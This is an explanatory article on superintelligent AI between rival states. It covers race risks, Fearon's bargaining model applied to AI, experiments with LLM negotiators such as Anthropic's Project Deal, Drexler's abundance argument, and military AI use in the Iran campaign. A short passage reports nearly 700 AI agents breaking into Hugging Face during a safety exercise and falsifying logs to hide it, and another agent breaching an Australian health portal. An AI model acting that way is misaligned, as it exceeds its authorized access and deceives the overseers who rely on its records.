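# Superintelligent AI in the hands of rival powers: conflict, divergent interests and strategy

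## The parties, the technology and the terms of the debate

Superintelligent AI in the hands of rival powers is a subject in international security and AI policy. It concerns what happens when states, or other parties with opposed interests, use very powerful AI against each other or fear that a rival soon will. Much writing on the dangers of advanced AI is about whether people can control such systems. Control does not remove the danger from rivalry, because an AI that obeys its owner perfectly can still do great harm to the owner's enemies.

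In practice the two problems are hard to separate. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a country racing to build the most powerful AI runs three risks: a rival may overtake it, the race may start a war, and humans may lose control of the systems, so that neither the developers nor their government can direct, correct or stop them. Arms races have always carried the first two risks, but the third is new and would affect the winner as well as the loser.

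No superintelligence has taken part in any dispute, between states or anyone else, and nobody has shown that one exists.

### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. Neither term has a precise boundary. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, uses a stricter definition of superintelligence: AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way". Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* notes that experts have not agreed on a technical threshold for superintelligence.

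Strategists worry most about how fast AGI might turn into superintelligence. AI systems already write code and run experiments for the companies that develop them. If they could do all AI research by themselves, each generation could design a better one, and do it faster than the last. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think that a hundred years of technological progress could well fit into ten years if developers keep scaling AI without an agreement to slow down. Sceptics answer that even a brilliant idea has to go through procurement and production before it changes anything, and that this takes time.

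How much a small lead matters between rivals depends on whether AI progress is steady or becomes an intelligence explosion. Under steady progress, a country that is six months behind stays roughly six months behind, but in an intelligence explosion the same gap could separate a state with ordinary AI from one with superintelligence.

### The US government's "super intelligence"

The US government now uses almost the same word for artificial intelligence in general. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reprints the full text and describes the order as an attempt to improve the technology's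 poor public image.

The order does not change the underlying definition, so SI covers whatever US law already counts as artificial intelligence. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* gives the statutory meaning as, roughly, a machine-based system that pursues human-defined objectives by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect real or virtual environments. This definition includes spam filters. The president's science adviser had sixty days to propose a new legal definition, so the official meaning may still change. In late November Trump also said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, would soon make the term mandatory. However, The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that a binding rule would probably need a formal rulemaking and could face a free-speech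 challenge.

This makes official statements easy to misread. Under the order's definition, the line "America is in a race for Super Intelligence" on the government's website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, refers to AI in general, though it sounds like a declared national bid for machines beyond human ability. The term has the same broad meaning in the name of the "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter (2026) reported the force's creation in October in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) warned of this confusion at the time. In general, research papers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far beyond humans, while US officials use "SI" to mean AI of any kind.

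### Where AI stands at the end of 2026

AI is already strong enough to matter in a conflict, above all in cyber operations. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the top tier of its scale for dangerous abilities. *AI #197*, an issue of Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter (2026), reports that by 3 December a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the latest frontier model (one of the most capable systems of the day). He judged it more intelligent than useful because it had become worse in many of the ways that matter in daily work.

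Some of the evidence on cyber capability comes from accidents. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that nearly 700 agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and then falsified logs to try to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

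A newer development concerns the encryption that states rely on. Mowshowitz reports a joint statement by the National Security Agency and two other US bodies on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Eight technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, joined the government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, meaning encryption that should withstand quantum computers. Mowshowitz took this as a warning that AI will crack things in ways nobody planned for, but he was still waiting for details when he wrote, and AI's exact role was unclear. If only one side knew how to read the other's military and diplomatic traffic, it would have a large, hidden advantage.

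*Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reported that a mathematician at Anthropic claimed on 21 November to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of the company's model Claude. Other mathematicians were still examining the proof. Outlook India describes a more modest result, in which an unreleased version of Claude improved a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2% while attempting the hypothesis. Two mathematicians examined that result, and it has a proof that a computer can verify. It is safest to treat the bound as established and the hypothesis as still open. Despite this progress, current systems still make basic errors in multi-step projects, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as cited by Outlook India. No AI has yet developed its own successor without human help.

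Forecasts for AGI and superintelligence are spread over decades. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 experts gave an even chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of that point. Most estimates have shortened since. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few researchers say it is already here. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving". In the same month Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, told the military readers of Defense One that experts thought superintelligence might come as soon as 2027. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives one of the later estimates, with a median expert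 date of 2050 for AGI, using a demanding definition and assuming that AGI comes before 2100.

Part of this spread comes from differing definitions, and some of the speakers have products to sell. Wang argues that models no longer lack the raw intelligence to surpass people in every field, but still need specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. If he is right, the remaining work is of a kind that companies know how to do, though the sceptics about production and procurement think it is the slow part. Governments have to act on some forecast before they know who is right, and two governments with different forecasts may frighten each other even if both are wrong.

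### The parties

The main parties are the United States and China. Trump's summary is "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The Chinese position is harder to read. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The two governments are talking while they compete. Before November's summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that they should have no illusions about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After it, he said that the two presidents wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

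Other states matter too. Seven besides the United States and China have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues think that a weaker nuclear state which is losing ground might be tempted to automate its launch decisions. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand", a system for ensuring retaliation even if an attack killed the leadership. Allies of the two leading powers can import AI they do not build, and the United States has a policy of exporting its AI to allies, from chips to models. Other states will be bystanders, as Australia was when an American company's agent got into its health portal.

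Private firms build the leading American systems, and their interests only partly overlap with their government's. Zuckerberg wrote in August 2026 in favour of actions that speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". Anthropic, by contrast, listed existential risk to humanity among the risk factors in its IPO prospectus, according to Tom's Hardware. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has published two essays that call for pacing the development of frontier AI. A state that wants to race, or to stop, has to persuade such firms or compel them.

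The other parties are private, such as litigants, business competitors, or a buyer and a seller who each send an AI to bargain. The stakes are smaller, but an AI still acts for one party, its principal, against another. The main difference is that courts can enforce contracts between private parties and punish fraud, whereas states have no such authority above them.

### Advantage, deterrence and attack

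The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the debate's central term, "decisive strategic advantage", in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined it as "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable" the leader "to achieve complete world domination". This wording appears in a post on the forum LessWrong that Mateusz wrote at the research group Convergence Analysis. Put more plainly, the term means a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals. People who want the United States to have such a lead tend to use other phrases. Amodei has written of "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, of "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz argues that these phrases all mean the same thing.

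The bar is high because a state can be much stronger than its opponent and still fail to get its way. Mateusz cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, though Iraq is a debatable example, since the invasion did topple Saddam Hussein. A first-mover advantage is a weaker notion. It is whatever the first state to obtain a capability gains over those that obtain it later, and it can be small or brief. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union did, but the Soviet Union still blockaded West Berlin during those years.

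Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that any lead in AI could be decisive. Deterrence works by threatening a response that would harm an attacker more than the attack could benefit it. The threat is credible only if the weapons behind it would survive an attack. If one state could destroy all of its rival's missiles in a surprise attack, the rival's threat would be empty, and in a crisis its leaders would be tempted to fire before they lost the chance. States avoid this with a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. When both sides have this capability, neither gains by striking first. To maintain it, they put missiles on mobile launchers and on submarines that an enemy cannot find, and they protect the communications that would carry the order to fire.

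Some analysts fear that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence by locating submarines and mobile launchers or by making an impenetrable missile defence possible. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite for the opposing view, thinks that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

A state that expects to lose its deterrent might attack before that happens. Writers often confuse preventive attacks with pre-emptive ones. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a pre-emptive attack responds to an assault that the attacker believes is imminent. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 was preventive. Its strike on the Egyptian air force in June 1967 is the standard example of pre-emption, although historians dispute whether Egypt was about to attack.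 Mateusz imagines China launching a "pre-emptive military strike" to keep the United States from completing a decisive AI, but by the standard definition that strike would be preventive, because it would respond to a future shift in power rather than an imminent assault. Leaders who pre-empt believe war is coming whatever they do, whereas leaders who attack preventively choose war when they could have had peace for now.

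### The evidence and the four views

Superintelligence does not exist yet, so people who write about its role in conflict rely on indirect evidence. Theory, mostly from the study of war and bargaining, shows what follows from a set of assumptions, which are then open to dispute. In simulations, researchers put current language models in charge of imaginary states and record what they do. Exercises take human experts or officials through an invented crisis, and so show how people reason when no lives are at stake. Laboratory experiments measure how current models behave, for instance when one bargains against another. Recent events, such as the Hugging Face break-in, involve systems well short of superintelligence and, so far, few deliberate attacks by one great power on another. Each kind of evidence needs a further argument for why it would apply to superintelligence.

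There are four competing views about what rival powers should do. The first is that a state, in most versions the United States with its allies, should build the most powerful AI before anyone else and keep the lead. The second is that states should deter each other's bids for dominance by threatening to sabotage them, a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The third is that rivals should agree to stop or slow the development of superintelligence. The fourth is that each state should make itself resilient enough that a rival's AI, or an AI that no one controls, could do only limited damage.

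Some strategists would rather not commit to one approach yet. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a paper from RAND, a US research organisation, which recommends a "Freedom of Action" strategy. Because so much about the path to superintelligence is unknown, the paper argues, the United States should spend money now to keep its options open, including on AI safety, technology to verify possible agreements, an overhaul of the security services and emergency plans. The strategy includes something from nearly every camp. Its weakness is that some options will not stay open, since two states cannot agree to stop short of superintelligence after one of them has built it.

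## Why an AI that serves one party can harm another

All four views assume that a rival's AI can be dangerous even when it works exactly as its owner intends, because owners want different things. Some of their interests are opposed. If two states claim the same island, or each wants to be the leading power, one gains only what the other loses. But rivals also share some interests. The United States and China would both suffer from a nuclear war, an accident with a powerful AI or the loss of control of one, so each benefits when the other avoids these things.

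Most disputes mix shared and conflicting interests. A buyer and a seller both want a sale but disagree about the price. Two states in an AI race may both prefer a slower, safer race, while each still wants to win it.

### Obedient AIs and their owners' quarrels

Many AI safety researchers work on intent alignment, the property of an AI that tries to do what its principal wants, regardless of what others want. Intent alignment serves rival powers' shared interests in avoiding accidents and keeping control of AI, because an obedient AI is less likely to cause an accident or escape control, but it doesn't resolve their opposed interests. Suppose two countries claim the same strait and each asks an obedient AI how to secure it. If both AIs do this well, each country has a better plan for securing the strait, but their claims still conflict.

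Developers could in principle build AI that weighs everyone's interests, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would want it. They expect governments to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's, and they expect those who do not put power first to lose influence to those who do. They think this could lead to catastrophe even if the AI is aligned.

Some writers hope that a superintelligence would work out the right moral values for itself and act on them. Such an AI might divide the strait fairly, but it would no longer be intent-aligned, since it would overrule an owner who wanted the whole strait. The hope is also doubtful, because philosophers dispute whether intelligent beings would converge on the same moral views, and an AI could know what is right without caring about it.

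### The security dilemma

Two states can threaten each other even if neither wants anything the other has. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes to be safer make another less safe, and the second state responds in kind. For example, one country might build an AI to find and repair flaws in its own computer networks. The same AI could find flaws in a neighbour's networks, and the neighbour cannot tell which use the builder intends. The neighbour therefore builds a similar system, which threatens the first country, and both end up spending a great deal of money without becoming safer.

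Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, connects the dilemma to anarchy, the political science term for the lack of any authority above states. With such an authority, states could bind themselves to use their weapons only in defence.

AI is likely to make the dilemma worse because it is hard to measure. Governments can count missiles and aircraft in satellite photographs, but Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI this way, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. A government that cannot tell how good a rival's AI is may assume the worst. The stakes also seem unusually high, because the first state to reach superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage.

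Fearon accepts that the security dilemma can cause arms races, but he does not think it explains war. Two frightened states could still negotiate, and since war is expensive, they have good reason to. To explain war, we have to explain why they fail to reach an agreement.

### How a stronger AI changes a bargain

Fearon starts from the premise that war is wasteful. Whatever the outcome of a war, both sides would have been better off agreeing to that outcome in advance without fighting. In his simple model, two states, A and B, dispute a prize. They can agree to split it, or they can fight, in which case the winner takes the whole prize and both sides suffer losses from the fighting.

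Suppose A and B are competing for a prize worth 100, and each would lose 10 by going to war. If each has a 0.5 probability of winning, war is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each side. Each should therefore refuse any split that gives it less than 40, which means B should refuse any split that gives A more than 60. The splits that give A between 40 and 60 are better than war for both sides, and they make up the bargaining range.

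The range of deals that both sides prefer to war is as wide as their combined costs of fighting. In Fearon's example, the prize is $100 and war would cost each side $20, so the range runs from about $30 to $70. There is room for a deal because the two sides can share the money they save by not fighting.

Now suppose A acquires an AI that raises its chance of winning to 0.8, perhaps by finding weaknesses in B's air defences, and both sides know it. War is now worth 70 to A and only 10 to B, so the bargaining range moves to between 70 and 90. If the two states settle in the middle each time, A's share rises from 50 to 80, and B loses 30 even though they don't fight. B's loss could be anywhere from 10 to 50, depending on where in each range they settle.

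In this example, B loses because its threat to fight gives it less bargaining power than before. This can happen without A's AI malfunctioning, deceiving anyone or attacking anything. Instead of land, the two sides could be bargaining over fishing rights, the terms of a trade agreement or a say in the rules of an international body.

The model depends on three assumptions. There must be some true probability that A would win, even if nobody knows it exactly. The prize must be divisible. Leaders must also like half the prize at least as much as a coin toss for all of it. Fearon thinks few leaders have failed this last condition, though he names Hitler as a possible exception. If leaders dislike risk, the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war is wider.

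### When the two sides disagree about their strength

In the example so far, B loses but there is no war. The situation is more dangerous if B does not believe in A's new AI. Suppose A thinks its chance of winning is 0.8 and B still thinks it is 0.5. A demands at least 70. B thinks war would be worth 40 to itself, so it offers A at most 60, and there is no deal that both would accept.

| What the sides believe about A's chance of winning | Cost of war to each side | Least A accepts | Most B offers | Bargaining range |
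|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 0.5 | 10 | 40 | 60 | 40 to 60 |
| Both say 0.8 | 10 | 70 | 90 | 70 to 90 |
| A says 0.8, B says 0.5 | 10 | 70 | 60 | None |
| A says 0.8, B says 0.5 | 20 | 60 | 70 | 60 to 70 |

The last row shows that a deal can still be possible when the two sides disagree, as long as the disagreement is no larger than the combined cost of war. Here the two estimates differ by 0.3, which is worth 30 on a prize of 100. That rules out a deal when war costs the two sides 20 between them, but not when it costs them 40.

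If A tells B that it has a powerful AI, B has little reason to believe A. Fearon argues that states have incentives to lie about their strength, and a weak state would make the same claim if it earned a better deal. A could prove the claim with a demonstration, but for some weapons this would be self-defeating. If A's advantage is a secret way into B's military networks, showing it to B allows B to close it.

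One of Fearon's historical examples is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5. Many Russians had a very low opinion of Japan's military. The historian Ian Nish, whom Fearon quotes, suggests that the Japanese army's secrecy may have been partly to blame. The British, who had recently become Japan's allies, had a better idea of what the army could do. Rendall and colleagues see a similar danger with AI. One side might enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were already compromised, and both might go to war expecting to win.

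Better AI advisers might remove some of these disagreements. Fearon distinguishes disagreements caused by private information from those caused by emotion or the difficulty of predicting a war. Leaders may believe their own propaganda about the courage of their troops, and competent analysts can reach different conclusions about a new technology. A very capable AI could plausibly correct errors of this kind, and Rendall and colleagues list fewer misperceptions among the possible benefits of AGI. But it could not make states share their private information, and secret AI capabilities would add to what they hide.

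Fearon's other main explanation for war is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it after growing stronger. This matters when power is still shifting, whereas the examples here compare fixed levels of strength.

### Experiments with unequal AI agents

In Fearon's model, AI changes the bargain by changing who would win a fight. A better AI might also be a better negotiator, and researchers can test this with current systems. The tests below all involve commerce.

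In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office over a week in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices and in what style. Each person had a budget of $100. The agents then wrote listings, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without human approval.

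Anthropic ran four versions of this market at the same time. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one version, an all-Opus one, was real, meaning that people handed over the goods afterwards. In that version the agents struck 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, across more than 500 listed items. The participants did not know which version was real, or that the models differed, until they had completed a survey.

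Opus, the stronger model, got better terms than Haiku. In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. In a broader estimate that compares prices for the same item across all four markets, an Opus seller earned $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, each about a fifth of the $12 median price. In one case, the two models sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer, Haiku for $38 and Opus for $65. The average price was $24.18 when an Opus seller faced a Haiku buyer and $18.63 when both sides had Opus, though the items sold may have differed.

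The people represented by Haiku hardly noticed that they had done worse. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they saw the results of every run in the survey, 17 preferred what Opus had got them and 11 preferred Haiku's results, a split that could easily be chance.

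Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. Aggressive sellers did get higher prices, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices.

The results call for caution because the participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and Anthropic sells the model that came out ahead. The evidence that Opus was more likely to sell any given item fell just short of statistical significance. Anthropic also notes that the models chose which deals to pursue, so part of the price gap could come from Opus finding better opportunities rather than haggling better.

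Still, an earlier preprint, *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), found much the same thing with other companies' models. Nine models bargained over electronics, vehicles and property in simulated sales. More capable models got larger discounts as buyers and conceded less as sellers. The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. Changing the buyer moved the average discount by only 2.6 percentage points when the weakest model, GPT-3.5, was the seller, while changing the seller moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. Some agents also made plain mistakes, such as spending more than their user's budget or selling below cost.

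OpenAI's o3 got the best prices as both buyer and seller, but it closed fewer deals than average, and other models made more total profit as sellers. A negotiator that pushes too hard in a shop loses a sale, but the same behavior in talks between two states that might fight could lead to war.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between large language models (LLMs) from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller bargained over quantity and payment, and only the buyer knew how much demand to expect. Stronger models reached deals that were worth more to the two sides combined. Before subtracting losses from delay, the flagship models achieved 98.9% of the largest possible joint gain, against 91.0% for the weakest group. The weakest group accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of cases, while the flagships never did.

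A model can be very good at finding a deal and still give most of the gain to the other side. Within one company's range, the stronger model usually kept a larger share. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer, against the same GPT-5.2 seller, the buyer's share fell from 37.9% to 35.2%. This pattern did not hold between companies. Alibaba's flagship Qwen model was highly capable, but it kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to other companies' flagships, while Google's Gemini kept 48%.

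Patience had the largest influence on the division. Liang and Xu's prompts told the agents how much each side would lose by waiting, and these numbers accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment's design produced. As bargaining theory predicts, the side that loses less by waiting can hold out for more. This result also qualifies Anthropic's finding that instructions barely matter, because an instruction about when to give in can decide the outcome, even though a rude tone may achieve little.

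Better agents usually seem to get their owners better terms, but not always. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) reads the early evidence as suggesting that whoever has the weaker agent will predictably lose out, but leaves open whether this would be worse than existing inequality. It mentions two proposed remedies, guaranteeing everyone a basic agent and certifying agents so that they deal only with others of similar ability. Neither has an obvious equivalent between states, because nobody can supply China with an AI negotiator as good as America's or stop the United States from using a better one.

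### What small trades can show about states

These experiments support the claim that an AI can leave another party worse off just by serving its owner well, without force or malfunction. Project Deal also shows that the other party may not realise it is worse off.

The results from Anthropic's market are much weaker evidence of how states would behave. The most important difference is that anyone in the market could refuse a deal and keep what they owned, while in Fearon's model the alternative to a deal is a war in which state B may lose everything. Anthropic also ran the whole market, so no agent had to worry that the other side would take the goods and not pay, but two governments have no organiser to prevent this.

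States would also pay more attention than people selling ping-pong balls. They have intelligence services and professional diplomats, so they would probably know that a rival was using a powerful AI. A government that feared being outwitted could slow the talks down, insist on human negotiators or refuse to talk at all. If it later discovered that it had made a bad deal, it could withdraw, because no court would enforce the agreement. So the fairness ratings are weak evidence that governments would fail to notice a disadvantage.

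Another problem is the size of the gap between the two sides. Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 came from the same company and period, whereas a superintelligence would negotiate far better than any human. It is unclear whether an advantage of a few dollars on a $12 item would grow in proportion to the gap, grow much faster, or level off once the other side had learned to say no. Simulated crises are closer to the real question but have their own problems.

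### Would abundance end the quarrel?

There is also a more hopeful argument that advanced AI could leave rivals with much less to fight about. The engineer Eric Drexler is its best-known advocate. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk to a conference of effective altruists, Drexler (2018) asked what would happen if AI multiplied the world's resources a thousandfold. He returned to the question in a 2024 essay with the same title. "Paretotopian" comes from the economist's term "Pareto-preferred", which describes a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off.

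Suppose two states each hold 50 of the world's 100 units of resources. If the total grows by half, to 150, and one state takes 90% of it, the other is left with 15, less than a third of what it had. If the total grows a thousandfold and one state takes 90%, the other still ends up with 10,000, or 200 times what it started with.

Drexler adds that extra resources matter less the more one has. He uses a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling is worth the same. If resources grow by half, grabbing 90% is worth about two and a half times as much as taking a fair share. If they grow a thousandfold, grabbing 90% is worth only about 9% more.

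Greed is also risky, since others will resist it. If a failed grab leaves a state with only what it had at the start, the grab is a good bet when its chance of success is above about 41% with 50% growth, or about 92% with thousandfold growth. If failure means a ruinous war, the chance of success must be higher still.

On a logarithmic scale, moving from half of the total to nine-tenths is worth the same amount however large the total is. Abundance therefore leaves the value of the extra share unchanged, but gives a state more to lose by fighting for it. Drexler replies, in a footnote to the essay, that most people would care more about doubling an income of $100,000 than about doubling a windfall of $100 million. He also says that the argument depends on leaders facing something like a single decision about the whole expansion. If growth arrives in stages, and each side secures its gains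 before the next, each stage may look more like the case in which greed is the better strategy.

In Fearon's terms, abundance raises the cost of war relative to the prize and so widens the bargaining range. In the table above, a deal became possible when the cost to each side rose from 10 to 20, even though the two sides still disagreed about their strength. This supports Drexler's argument. Rendall and colleagues cite him, along with MacAskill and Moorhouse, for the idea that scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict.

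AI might also find settlements that people miss. Most international disputes have many parts, so a state that gives way on one can receive something on another. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. According to Fearon, even Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts rather than fight over them. An AI could search through far more such deals than a team of diplomats. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the flagship models took more rounds to agree than the weak ones and ended up with more joint value, which would be consistent with a wider search. However, the models took almost three rounds on average, where theory predicts 1.25, and if deals lose value with delay, this used up between 21% and 34% of the possible gain.

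Getting a settlement accepted at home is often harder than finding one. The Franco-Prussian War was set off by a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. In theory the two candidates could have alternated, but nobody at home would have accepted that. Fearon suspects that when an issue seems impossible to divide, the cause is usually domestic politics rather than the issue itself. He notes that nationalism has made it much harder for leaders to trade land than it was for princes in earlier centuries. Even if an AI proposed an ingenious swap of territory, voters could still reject it.

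The main objection to the abundance argument is that growth does not multiply everything. The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" for some of the exceptions. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2026) argues that Hirsch meant scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed. A thousandfold increase in output would not create a second Taiwan or Jerusalem, or allow two countries to both be the most powerful in the world.

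Relative power is the hardest case. The state that ends up with 10% of a vastly larger total is 200 times richer than before, but its rival, once its equal, now has nine times its resources. If the rival turns those resources into weapons, the poorer state becomes less likely to win a war, which weakens its bargaining position in every later dispute, including disputes over the wealth it has just gained. It might reasonably prefer an equal share of a smaller total.

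Drexler thinks that abundance can make differences in wealth matter less, and seriously suggests in the talk that the billionaires would build starships while the global poor had only orbital spacecraft. But he concedes in the essay that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic". He answers that states could build truly defensive systems, so that one side's resources would no longer threaten the other's security. This would also remove the security dilemma. He asserts that such stability is possible but says that the details are beyond the scope of the essay. Some of the analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite expect AI to favour attackers instead.

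The abundance argument therefore depends on an unproven claim about defence. Growth gives states less reason to fight over oil or farmland, but they can still fear each other unless that claim is true. If it is true, even a state that received the smaller share could safely accept the deal.

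## How AI is used in conflicts now, and who controls it

Armies and intelligence services already use AI against their enemies, so there is some evidence about what it does for attackers and defenders. Much of the public evidence comes from governments and companies that want the technology to look good, and claims about speed are easier to find than figures on mistakes.

### Finding and choosing targets

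The best-documented case is the American air and missile campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the Pentagon relied on a program called the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons.

Maven, which the data company Palantir built, puts information from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. Image-recognition models search the pictures and draw a yellow box around anything that might be a target. A human analyst checks the label. The software then suggests which aircraft or missiles could hit the target, taking into account distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can order the strike on the same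 screen and watch what happens.

Much of the benefit comes from gathering data automatically. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, said people used to spend 97% of their time collecting information and 3% analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting team of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war.

Language models came later. Anthropic's Claude was the first model from a frontier company on the Pentagon's classified networks, and it let analysts query Maven in ordinary English. Such models can also look for patterns across thousands of detections from the image-recognition software. One unnamed official estimated that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition.

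Claude's role in Iran is less clear. Hvylya's *1,000 targets in 24 hours*, citing The Washington Post, says that Maven and Claude together suggested targets, ranked them by importance and gave their coordinates. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) stresses that Claude was one part of a much larger system. Both accounts can be true, since several programs and people may contribute to a single suggestion.

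US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. By 9 April they had struck more than 13,000, according to Central Command figures in Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. That works out at about 300 a day after the first day. The later rate is probably a better guide to what AI adds, because planners can prepare the first day's list long before a war.

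CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous, but it gives no error rates from before or after the system arrived. In The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), Noah Sylvia of RUSI, a British defence think tank, says that the faster pace put commanders under more pressure to produce targets. People under pressure are prone to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly, a tendency known as automation bias.

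On the first day of the war, a strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed over 170 people, most of them students. Klare cites a New York Times report that US investigators had found the United States responsible. The finding does not show that AI chose the school, and armies made such mistakes long before they had AI. But when a process produces hundreds of targets a day, people have less time to catch an error in any one of them.

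Current systems mostly look for things that analysts already know how to recognise. A much stronger AI might find what an enemy has hidden by piecing together clues that no analyst would connect. If it could find mobile missile launchers this way, it would threaten a rival's second-strike capability.

### Planning and command

Maven is also becoming a tool for running a war. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, made it a permanent programme and called for AI-enabled decisions to become the "cornerstone" of the Pentagon's plan to connect all its forces. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at a US intelligence agency, says language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and draw up possible responses.

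There is less evidence about the use of AI in planning than in targeting. A 2023 public demonstration by Palantir used an invented scenario to show features that the company hoped to build. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide the wider plan.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said that AI had cut some tasks from days to seconds but that humans would always make the final decision to shoot, DefenseScoop reported. It is unclear how much control that gives the human. A general who picks one of three plans that an AI proposes makes the final choice, but he may never see the alternatives. If the AI were much stronger, he might not be able to judge even those three. He could ask for time to study them, but if the enemy's AI plans just as fast, he could lose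 the battle by waiting.

### Drones

Many Ukrainian drones use AI, so GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* draws too neat a distinction when it calls Ukraine the first drone war and Iran the first AI war. The drones use AI mainly to defeat jamming. A human pilot usually steers a small attack drone by radio, and the enemy tries to cut the link as the drone gets close. With AI guidance, the pilot selects a target on the video feed and the software flies the last stretch alone. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that this raised the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%.

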